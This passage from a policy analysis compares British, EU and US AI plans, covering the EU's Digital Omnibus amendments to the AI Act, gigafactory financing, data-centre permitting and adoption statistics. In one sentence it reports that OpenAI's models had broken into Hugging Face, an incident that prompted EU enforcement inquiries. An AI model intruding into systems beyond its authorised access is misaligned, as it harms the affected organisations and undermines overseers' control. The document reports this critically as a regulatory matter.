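The EU's April 2025 plan raised the "possible simplification" of the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also amends EU rules on machinery and civil aviation. The amendments to the Act are the best test of whether the EU gave up its risk rules or only postponed them.

### From the proposal to the law

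EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024. By June 2026 the Commission had proposed ten packages of amendments to EU laws, on subjects from farming to defence, according to the Council of the EU's announcement of the Omnibus. The AI amendments were part of the seventh package. The Commission submitted them on 19 November 2025, according to the Council's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

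The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. The stated reason for giving companies more time was that the technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, although the deadline had been August 2025, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

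Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says the Commission first wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support for companies, such as standards. The Commission set December 2027 and August 2028 only as the latest possible dates. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council then made the Commission's latest dates the actual starting dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but the rules cannot start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

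MEPs adopted their negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law. They reached an agreement on 7 May.

Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (the European Parliament's *AI Act*). Votes against had barely increased since March, but abstentions had risen more than sevenfold, so many MEPs who had backed the opening position apparently did not want to endorse the compromise. The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply.

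### The new timetable

The new dates below come from the regulation's text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
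| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency rules, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

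For some products the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. The original Act exempted high-risk systems on the market before the rules started, unless the provider later changed their design significantly. The Omnibus keeps this exemption but ties it to the later dates.

A company that begins selling recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, because one sale before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. Under the original timetable, the company would have had to comply from the first sale. Providers that redesign their software will lose the exemption, so the rule favours products that stay the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

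### What became lighter

The Omnibus also loosened one duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" this understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. This change contradicts the statement in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, that nothing already in force was rolled back.

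Most of the other reductions concern the high-risk rules that had not yet started:

- Machinery: the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machines that contain AI. The Commission must write corresponding health and safety requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.
- Other regulated products: the Commission must identify where the Act repeats requirements in laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It can then limit the Act's requirements, but only if the other law protects people at least as well.
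- Safety components: software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, software that shortens waiting times would usually escape the high-risk rules, while software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not.
- Medium-sized companies: firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business get some of the same relief, including simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines.
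- Registration: a provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although it belongs to a listed area, must still enter it in a public EU database but can give fewer details.

The Commission's measures will determine whether the changes for products reduce protection. The regulation requires the Commission to keep the level of protection in machinery law "consistent" with the Act. Either Parliament or the Council can block the measures, but only within a few months. If the Commission is late, machines with AI could reach the market without specific AI requirements, though general machinery law would still apply.

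The amendments allow companies to use sensitive personal data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in any AI system if no other data would do. The Act previously allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. An employer cannot easily tell whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity. But more companies will now handle data that could seriously harm people if it leaked, so they must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

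### The new ban and the AI Office

Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects this scandal to the Omnibus's main addition, a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

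The ban covers apps built to make such images, as well as any general image generator from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards, such as filters. Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make the images, not if they produce one by accident. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

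The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A week earlier, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports.

For the largest companies, however, enforcement no longer depends on national authorities. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, order access to a system and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. National authorities remain responsible for the many small apps built on another company's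 model.

The AI Office's new role makes the Act easier to enforce against a few powerful firms. But if the office lacks staff, those firms could have a weaker supervisor than before. The regulation requires the office to have adequate resources but provides no budget.

### General-purpose models

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged. Independent experts had drafted a Code of Practice to show providers how to comply, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers whose models pose systemic risk.

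Under the safety chapter, a company writes down how it will assess systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. It examines its models for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. It also reports serious incidents to the AI Office.

The companies that signed the Code in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

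Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that have not signed, such as Meta. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must find another way. Signing does not create a "presumption of conformity", so the AI Office may still find that a signatory has broken the law. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that a document with such limited legal effect did not need one.

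The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. The original *Article 113, EU AI Act* excluded fines for model providers from the rules that started in August 2025. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before their release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It has also opened separate complaints channels for the public and for companies that build products on these models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

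The Commission acquired these powers within weeks of learning that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI developers as the first test of enforcement. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

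Restricting a model is a much bigger step than asking questions, and the AI Office may never take it. But the EU kept its frontier rules on schedule in the same summer that it postponed the rules for recruitment software. If it were retreating from risk-focused governance in general, it would probably have postponed both.

Most of the transparency rules also started on time. The rule for chatbots has applied since August 2026, and a shop that uses cameras to read its customers' emotions must now put up a notice. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the extra four months applied only to the machine-readable marking of generated content. The Commission had asked for six months.

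### The abandoned liability directive

The EU did abandon one safety measure outright, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that this fault caused the damage, which is difficult when only the company knows how its system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to what its system did, unless the company disproved it.

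In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. It withdrew the proposal later that year.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove that a defect caused harm. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could claim compensation under it. But it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software, or a borrower wrongly refused a loan, has to rely on older laws against discrimination and on data protection law.

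The postponed high-risk rules were also meant to protect these people, among others. Until December 2027, they have neither those preventive rules nor the extra help in court that the Commission once proposed.

### Lost protection, a needed delay or a cosmetic change

Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, warned in 2025 that simplifying the Act could gut it. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected her as one of its two chairs. The Omnibus only partly justifies her fear, because it keeps the core duties for providers of high-risk systems and the eight original bans. The EU also added a ninth ban.

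But people did lose some protection. The delay is temporary, while the exemption for systems sold before the new dates can last as long as a product stays on the market. According to the regulation, the changes are meant to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". That is a fair description of the rules for most new products after the deadlines, but not for someone whom an exempt system unfairly rejects in 2029. The number of people affected will depend on how many companies launch products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them.

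Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, described it as "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". On this view, the delay was necessary because companies could not sensibly prepare for requirements that still lacked details. The argument is strong for a small manufacturer, which might otherwise pay consultants to guess what a standard will require, then have to redo the work.

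However, late standards do not justify the law's permanent exemption for systems that went on sale during the delay, or its lower maximum fines for medium-sized firms. The other lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, gave a broader justification. She told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape so that they would build their companies in Europe. This growth-first argument would support lighter rules even if every standard had been ready.

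The fixed dates could also weaken McNamara's argument. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can make the same case for another delay, and the EU will have a precedent for granting it.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint to Lazaro Cabrera's. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only delayed the requirements. She is largely right about the listed uses. A bank that buys a new credit-scoring system in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as it would have in 2026. She is less convincing about products, since the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery makers, and the narrower definition of a safety component frees some other manufacturers from the high-risk rules altogether.

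Raposo and McNamara agree that the core of the Act survived but disagree about whether it should have. Companies that launch listed high-risk systems after 2 December 2027 will provide the first evidence of what the rules cost and how much harm they prevent.

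## Infrastructure and adoption in the three plans

All three governments wanted more data centres and wider use of AI. They differed on how much public money to spend and how far to relax environmental rules for builders. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's rules and fell behind on the supercomputers it had promised a year earlier.

| | UK plan | EU plan | US plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | At least 20 times more for research by 2030 | 13 AI factories and up to five gigafactories of over 100,000 chips each | Wider access for researchers, largely to private companies' computers |
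| Private data centres | AI Growth Zones with faster planning approval | At least triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years | Fewer environmental reviews; sites on federal land |
| Electricity | Faster supply of clean power to the zones | A roadmap for connecting data centres to the grid | Keep existing power plants open, upgrade lines, add steady sources |
| Environmental rules | Faster approvals, with steps to limit environmental harm | Simpler permits for efficient projects; safeguards stay | Looser rules on air, water and contaminated land |
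| Money | No total | €200 billion, mostly private, including €20 billion for gigafactories | No total |
| Use by business | Champions for key industries; help for small firms | Apply AI Strategy and innovation hubs | "Try-first" culture, sandboxes and sector standards |
| Use by government | "Scan > Pilot > Scale" | AI in healthcare, justice, education and administration | Language models for all staff who could benefit |
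| Steps taken since | A public supercomputer opened in Bristol; ministers chose several zones | 19 AI factories under way; gigafactory bidding still open; data centre law still in Parliament | Trump ordered faster permits; the Energy Department chose four sites |

### Public computing power

Matt Clifford divided the compute Britain would need into three kinds. The state owns or allocates "sovereign" compute, private companies own "domestic" compute on British soil, and allies share "international" compute by agreement. He expected the sovereign kind to be the smallest, but wanted some so that ministers could quickly give computing time to a research project or keep critical services running if the market failed.

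The main target in the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan is to expand the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI research, at least 20-fold by 2030. The plan also calls for programme directors who can give a lot of computing time to a few important projects, because dividing it among many would achieve little.

A 20-fold rise doesn't require 20 times the money. In a footnote, Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computation as it did when he wrote:

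20 times the computation ÷ 8 times the computation per pound = 2.5 times the spending

If the chips in the original resource had cost £100 million, for example, chips with 20 times the power would cost £250 million in 2030. But only a buyer who waits until 2030 gets the full eightfold improvement. If chips improve at a steady rate, a pound spent halfway through the period buys about 2.8 times as much computing power as at the start, so the same expansion would cost about £700 million. Waiting saves money but leaves researchers with less computing power in the meantime. Buildings, staff and electricity add to the cost, and they don't necessarily get cheaper along with chips.

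Electricity use is harder to work out because Clifford's footnote also assumes "4x less power", which could mean two things. If each calculation needs a quarter of the power, the expanded resource would use five times as much electricity as the original. If each pound's worth of chips needs a quarter of the power, it would use less than the original did.

Even this expansion might leave British researchers further behind the frontier. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", and he assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold in five years. The planned 20-fold increase matches little more than two years of that growth. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, added a large amount of capacity to the resource when it opened in July 2025. It was a start on the 2030 target, though the Conservatives had announced the machine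 before Labour came to power.

The EU already had a network of public supercomputers, which member states and the Commission run through a joint body called EuroHPC. An "AI factory" combines one of these computers with data, training and staff who help companies use it. By March 2025 the European Commission had selected 13, spread over 17 member states and two partner countries. It planned to buy nine new supercomputers and upgrade another, which would more than triple the network's capacity for AI. Start-ups and small firms would get priority. Countries without a suitable computer could open an "antenna", an office that gives local users remote access to a factory elsewhere.

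The EU has since exceeded that number. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 19 AI factories and 13 antennas. The Commission had said all the selected factories would be fully operational by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 EuroHPC was still "overseeing the implementation" of the 19.

The White House set no target for public compute. According to AGORA's copy of the US plan, it wanted technology companies to give researchers more access to their computers, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, an existing pilot scheme. It also wanted to help create a financial market for compute. Cloud companies often require long contracts that a university or a start-up cannot afford. In a market like those for oil or wheat, a laboratory could buy a week of computing at today's price or fix a price now for next year. This would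 help customers who need a lot of compute for a short time. It would do less for those who cannot afford the market price, a group that the British and European schemes can subsidise.

### What a gigafactory costs

The EU's most powerful AI factories have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission thought that the next generation of frontier models would need far more, so it proposed up to five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each. Of the €200 billion in von der Leyen's InvestAI initiative, €20 billion was for these sites. That gives:

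- €20 billion ÷ 5 sites = €4 billion per site
- €4 billion ÷ 100,000 chips = €40,000 per chip

The second figure has to cover each chip and its share of the building, the cooling, the network and the grid connection. The Commission also mentioned operating expenses when it described how much a gigafactory would need. Since each site was to have more than 100,000 chips, at most €40,000 would be available per chip.

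The budget now looks tight. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission later put the cost of each site at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, and the original sum only just covers the low end of that range. At 100,000 chips per site, the cost is €40,000 to €50,000 or more per chip.

The funding rules suggest an even higher cost for the largest sites. The EU will contribute at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, up to €1 billion for a large site. To receive the full €1 billion, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, or €59,000 per chip for 100,000 chips. A consortium could spend less and receive less, but the officials who set the maximum presumably thought that someone might reach it. The original €4 billion would not cover that equipment, let alone a building.

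By the time EuroHPC opened the bidding in July 2026, the project had grown to as many as seven sites, in two sizes, and a hoped-for €30 billion. The chip numbers below are minimums from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), slides it presented in June and marked as preliminary. The sums are from CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

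| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase, per site | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Only the three large sites would have to reach the size the Commission originally promised for all five, and only after expanding. But the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips, compared with 500,000 in the 2025 plan. Dividing €30 billion by 600,000 gives €50,000 per chip, a quarter more than in that plan.

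The promise of chips has also become a promise of a fixed amount of computing power, because EuroHPC measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. If a newer chip does the work of four H100s, a consortium can meet the 100,000 minimum with 25,000 of them. Measuring capacity this way is a sensible way to compare bids that use different hardware.

If Clifford's assumption about chip prices holds, the same money will buy about three and a half times as much computation in 2028 as in 2025. A gigafactory with a fixed amount of computing power could therefore cost less if it is built later. But American and Chinese developers can buy the same or similar chips, so a site that would have been near the frontier in 2025 may be well behind it when it opens.

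### Public money, private money and the missing bids

Companies were to provide most of InvestAI's €200 billion, and even the €20 billion for gigafactories was to combine public grants and guarantees with private investment.

Under the 2026 call for bids, up to €10 billion is to come from the EU and its member states, and DW reports that private investors are to put up the remaining €20 billion. If every site received the maximum, the EU would contribute €1 billion for the opening phase and €4 billion for the expansion, and member states would have to match both amounts. Only the €1 billion comes from the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget starting in 2028, which the EU has not yet adopted. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, therefore described only about €1 billion as committed.

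The public money will also arrive late. Regulation 2026/150, which made the gigafactories legally possible, allowed the EU either to help pay for the equipment or to promise to buy computing time, and EuroHPC chose the second option. A consortium has to raise the money and build the site, and the EU and member states start paying once EuroHPC has accepted the site as ready for use. In return, researchers, public authorities and companies get a guaranteed share of the computing power.

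This protects taxpayers from paying for a data centre that nobody finishes. It also gives a consortium one dependable customer, which should make banks more willing to lend. But the consortium carries the construction risk and has to find buyers for the rest of its capacity. Open Future expects that these buyers will probably include the large American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. The rules allow this, and such customers may run their part of a site largely on their own terms.

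Investors seemed enthusiastic at first. Henna Virkkunen said respondents to an early, non-binding call had expressed interest in gigafactories worth more than €230 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*. That is over seven times what the EU hopes to raise. Expressing interest takes little effort, though, whereas a bid requires a site, a power supply, lenders and customers.

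The official call was due in the last quarter of 2025. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* later gave the date as "February 2026 or later", and EuroHPC opened the bidding on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC had received no bids. This may be less serious than it looks, because companies often submit large bids in the last days before a deadline, and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

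On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit their share. So part of the public money was missing, as well as the private money. At the end of November, the deadline for the large sites moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders longer to prepare. One bidder is a Spanish consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

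In December 2026, more than a year and a half after the plan came out, the EU had not selected any gigafactories. The Commission still expected to choose the winning sites in early 2027. They would then have up to 18 months to open and up to another year to expand. On that timetable, the first site with 100,000 chips would be complete in 2029 at the earliest, if the next EU budget includes the money.

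Britain and the United States named no comparable sums. Clifford asked ministers for a ten-year investment commitment without putting a figure on it, and he expected private and foreign capital to pay for most data centres. The White House offered land and faster permits to companies that were already spending heavily. Without stated sums, it is harder to show that either government has missed a funding target. Most of the EU's larger figures were for investment it hoped private investors would make, so they are not evidence that it was spending more public money on AI.

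### Permits, land and electricity

A company that wants to build a data centre needs a site, permission to build on it and a lot of electricity. A delay in getting any of these can hold up the whole project, even when it is funded.

Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up planning approval and the supply of clean power. He thought former industrial towns and coastal Scotland would be suitable, since some of these places already have large grid connections. He suggested starting with the UK Atomic Energy Authority's headquarters at Culham in Oxfordshire, which has plenty of land and power. He also asked ministers to consider a separate planning category for data centres outside the zones.

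Ministers chose Culham as the first zone, and by the end of 2025 they had added others in north-east England and in north and south Wales. In the autumn of 2026, Narayan said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres for superintelligence. That is a very high standard, and a country can have a useful data centre industry without meeting it, but his remark suggests that the zones had not yet changed Britain's position much.

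In the EU, getting a building permit and environmental approvals for a data centre often takes more than 48 months. The Commission wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17% to 25% a year. A company that applied for a permit when the plan came out could spend most of that time waiting for an answer.

To shorten the wait, the Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act by March 2026 and proposed it on 3 June. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes "data centre acceleration zones" with simpler permits, an idea close to the British one. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) adds that projects that meet sustainability criteria would get priority for grid connections. The law firm puts the investment needed at about €200 billion,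 most of it private. This estimate is separate from von der Leyen's €200 billion for AI in general, and adding the two could count the same data centre twice.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the one for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act a negative second opinion before letting the work go ahead (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Several European organisations supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory because it favours European suppliers. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) shows that MEPs wanted the act to give Europe more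 control over its technology and help its industry grow.

The law and the target date have both been delayed. In April 2025, the goal of tripling capacity in five to seven years meant 2030 to 2032. The June 2026 proposal repeats the goal and the five-to-seven-year timeframe, which now means 2031 to 2033.

The White House went furthest in relaxing rules, and most of its proposals concern environmental law:

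- **Reviews.** Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency has to study the likely environmental effects before it approves a project. The White House wanted new "categorical exclusions" to spare data centre work that normally has no significant effect from detailed study.
- **Wetlands.** A builder who fills in a wetland or stream usually needs a permit under the Clean Water Act. The White House wanted to explore a single nationwide permit for data centres. Builders would not have to notify the authorities before starting.
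- **Pollution.** Agencies would streamline or reduce rules under the laws on clean air, clean water and the clean-up of contaminated land.
- **Timetables.** More data centre projects would join FAST-41, a programme that coordinates the permits for large projects and sets dates for decisions.
- **Land.** Agencies with a lot of land would look for places to build large data centres and the power plants to run them.

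These measures differ in how much protection they could remove. A firm timetable mainly prevents delays in handling applications. The wetlands permit could remove a real check, because an official who receives no notice of a project cannot ask the company to move its building away from a stream. The exclusions fall in between, depending on what agencies decide is "normally" harmless. A small extension to an existing data centre may well be harmless, but a new site with its own gas turbines probably isn't.

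The US plan's permitting measures have limited reach because federal review applies only to projects that need a federal decision, such as those on federal land. A company building on private land may need few federal permits and depend mainly on state and local officials, whom the White House cannot instruct. Building on federal land avoids some of that difficulty. The day after the plan came out, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.

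All three governments wanted faster approvals, but they asked for different things in return. The Commission would give simpler permits to projects that use energy and water efficiently, and said it would keep environmental and health safeguards. Clifford asked the government to limit the environmental and security risks of AI infrastructure and to support more sustainable hardware, but he did not make either a condition for a place in a growth zone. The White House attached no environmental condition to its exemptions. Its main condition was a security rule that barred companies from using equipment from foreign adversaries in the computers or in the energy and telecommunications systems that support them.

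The plans also differed on power stations. Clifford wanted clean power, and the Commission was concerned about the effect of data centres on decarbonisation and on other electricity users. The White House wanted "dispatchable" sources, which can produce electricity on demand, and named geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion. It also opposed closing existing plants too early. Delaying closures would keep some coal and gas plants running longer, with more pollution for people nearby, but it is one of the fastest ways to avoid a shortage because a new nuclear plant takes many years to build.

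Some of the American proposals for the grid would help almost anywhere. Better equipment and control systems let existing lines carry more electricity, which avoids the long wait for new ones. Large users could also cut their consumption at critical times. A data centre training a model can often pause for an hour on a very hot afternoon, when air conditioning raises demand, but one answering hospital queries can't do this so easily. The Commission likewise promised measures on flexible demand in its energy roadmap, along with a water strategy to encourage reuse and dry cooling.

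### Getting people to use AI

Data centres produce little benefit if few people use what runs on them. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was now the "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the technology itself. Clifford and the Commission had reached similar conclusions. They disagreed about how much testing should come before wide use.

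For public services, Clifford proposed a sequence that he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale":

1. Scan: each of the government's main missions gets an AI lead, who looks for problems that AI might solve. A central team follows what new systems can do and talks to suppliers.
2. Pilot: officials build a prototype or buy one through a quick, small contract. They evaluate it and publish the results.
3. Scale: the government picks the pilots that worked, funds them centrally and spreads them to other organisations.

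The purchasing rules would follow the same steps. A hospital spending a small amount on a trial would face few controls, and the paperwork would increase with the size of the contract. At present a start-up may have to complete much of the same paperwork for a small trial as for a national contract, which favours big suppliers with staff to do it. Clifford also wanted the government to pay start-ups for the bidding rounds they got through, and to pay its own technical AI staff at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

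His example of scaling was a £21 million fund for AI in medical imaging. The money went to twelve networks covering 66 hospital trusts in England, or about £320,000 per trust, and helped them analyse chest X-rays and scans for lung cancer. He had less evidence elsewhere. His claim that AI assistants free up as much as 20% of an employee's time comes from interviews with business leaders. A tool for marking the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds reached 92% accuracy in a pilot, or about one mistake in every twelve or thirteen judgements. Teachers who check the results will catch many of these mistakes, but the same error rate becomes more serious if the government scales up the tool and teachers stop checking.

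The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, concentrates on industries in which Europe is already strong, such as manufacturing, cars, pharmaceuticals and aerospace, but also covers public services. European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that reach 85% of Europe's regions, help firms train staff, find funding and test technology before investing in it. From December 2025 the hubs were to become "Experience Centres for AI".

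One of the Commission's examples is Canmartex, a small Spanish textile firm that was losing fabric to defects. With help from a hub, it developed a system of cameras and software that detects problems in knitting machines as they happen. This kind of support suits a firm that has a clear problem but no AI engineers. The Commission naturally chose successful cases, so its examples do not show how many firms tried something with a hub and gave up.

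The White House wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry. Firms and researchers would test AI tools quickly in regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", and share their data and results openly. As part of its work on sector standards, NIST would also measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The main difference from Clifford's approach is that he wanted results before wide use, while the White House was more willing to gather them along the way.

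The White House wanted to require federal agencies to give frontier language models, with training, to all employees whose work could benefit, "to the maximum extent practicable". In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, which temporarily removed cost as an obstacle. The White House also wanted the defence department to list tasks that AI could automate and to try to make each successful automation permanent.

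Broad access helps because employees often know better than a central team which parts of their work a chatbot could do, but it also spreads mistakes faster. An official who uses a model to shorten a memo can see whether the result is any good, but one who uses it to summarise 400 pages of medical evidence for a benefits claim may not notice that it left out the important page. Clifford's approach is safer for tasks like summarising the evidence but needlessly slow for tasks like shortening the memo, so a sensible government would probably combine it with broad access.

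### What the adoption figures measure

The Commission's figure of 13.5% of EU companies using AI in 2024 comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A year later Eurostat put the share at 20%. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in September 2025 that 23% of businesses were using some form of AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for August 2025 was just under 10%.

Eurostat and the Census Bureau measure AI use differently, so their figures do not show that European companies were twice as likely to use AI as American ones. Eurostat covers only businesses with at least ten workers and counts those that use at least one AI technology, such as speech recognition or text analysis. The Census Bureau includes very small firms, and at the time it asked only whether businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. A four-employee bakery whose owner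 writes emails with a chatbot would be left out of the European survey and would probably count as a non-user in the American one. The American share jumped when the Census Bureau widened its question at the end of 2025 to cover any business function.

Each series is more useful for tracking one place over time, as long as the question stays the same. Even then, a rise in adoption does not show that a government's plan worked. The Apply AI Strategy came out too late in 2025 to explain the increase Eurostat recorded that year. Companies were adopting AI anyway, as chatbots improved and software suppliers added AI to products that offices already had.

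The surveys also count a firm that has tried one AI tool the same as a firm that has reorganised its whole production around AI. The American idea of measuring productivity on realistic tasks would be a more informative way to judge the plans, because all three governments promised growth and a company can use AI every day without producing more.

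## How far each plan sets safety aside

A government can promote AI and still make developers take precautions. How far the UK, the EU and the US did so depends on the content of each plan, what the law already required and what officials did afterwards. The table compares the plans on five questions.

| Question | UK plan | EU plan | US plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it name? | "The most significant risks", without a list; the interests of marginalised groups | Threats to safety and fundamental rights, in general terms | Weapons, cyberattacks, engineered diseases, deepfakes, unpredictable models, political bias |
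| Which binding duties on developers were in force when it appeared? | None specific to AI; general law on data and equality | The AI Act's bans and staff-training duty; EU privacy law | No general federal AI law; some state laws |
| Does it add, keep or remove any? | Adds none, but ministers promised to consult on a frontier law | Keeps them, but opens a consultation on simplifying them | Adds no safety duty; seeks to repeal federal rules and discourage state ones |
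| Who tests frontier models, and can that body compel access? | AISI; no | The AI Office; yes, since August 2026 | CAISI; no |
| What did the government do afterwards? | Renamed AISI, rejected a frontier law and proposed narrower powers over AI cyber incidents | Postponed the high-risk rules, kept the frontier rules on schedule and added a ban | Fought state laws, agreed a voluntary accord with developers and drew CAISI closer to the White House |

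When each plan came out, no national or EU law in force required developers to test a frontier model before releasing it. The EU was closest, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in less than four months. The United States had cancelled its reporting duty six months before its plan, and Britain had never had one.

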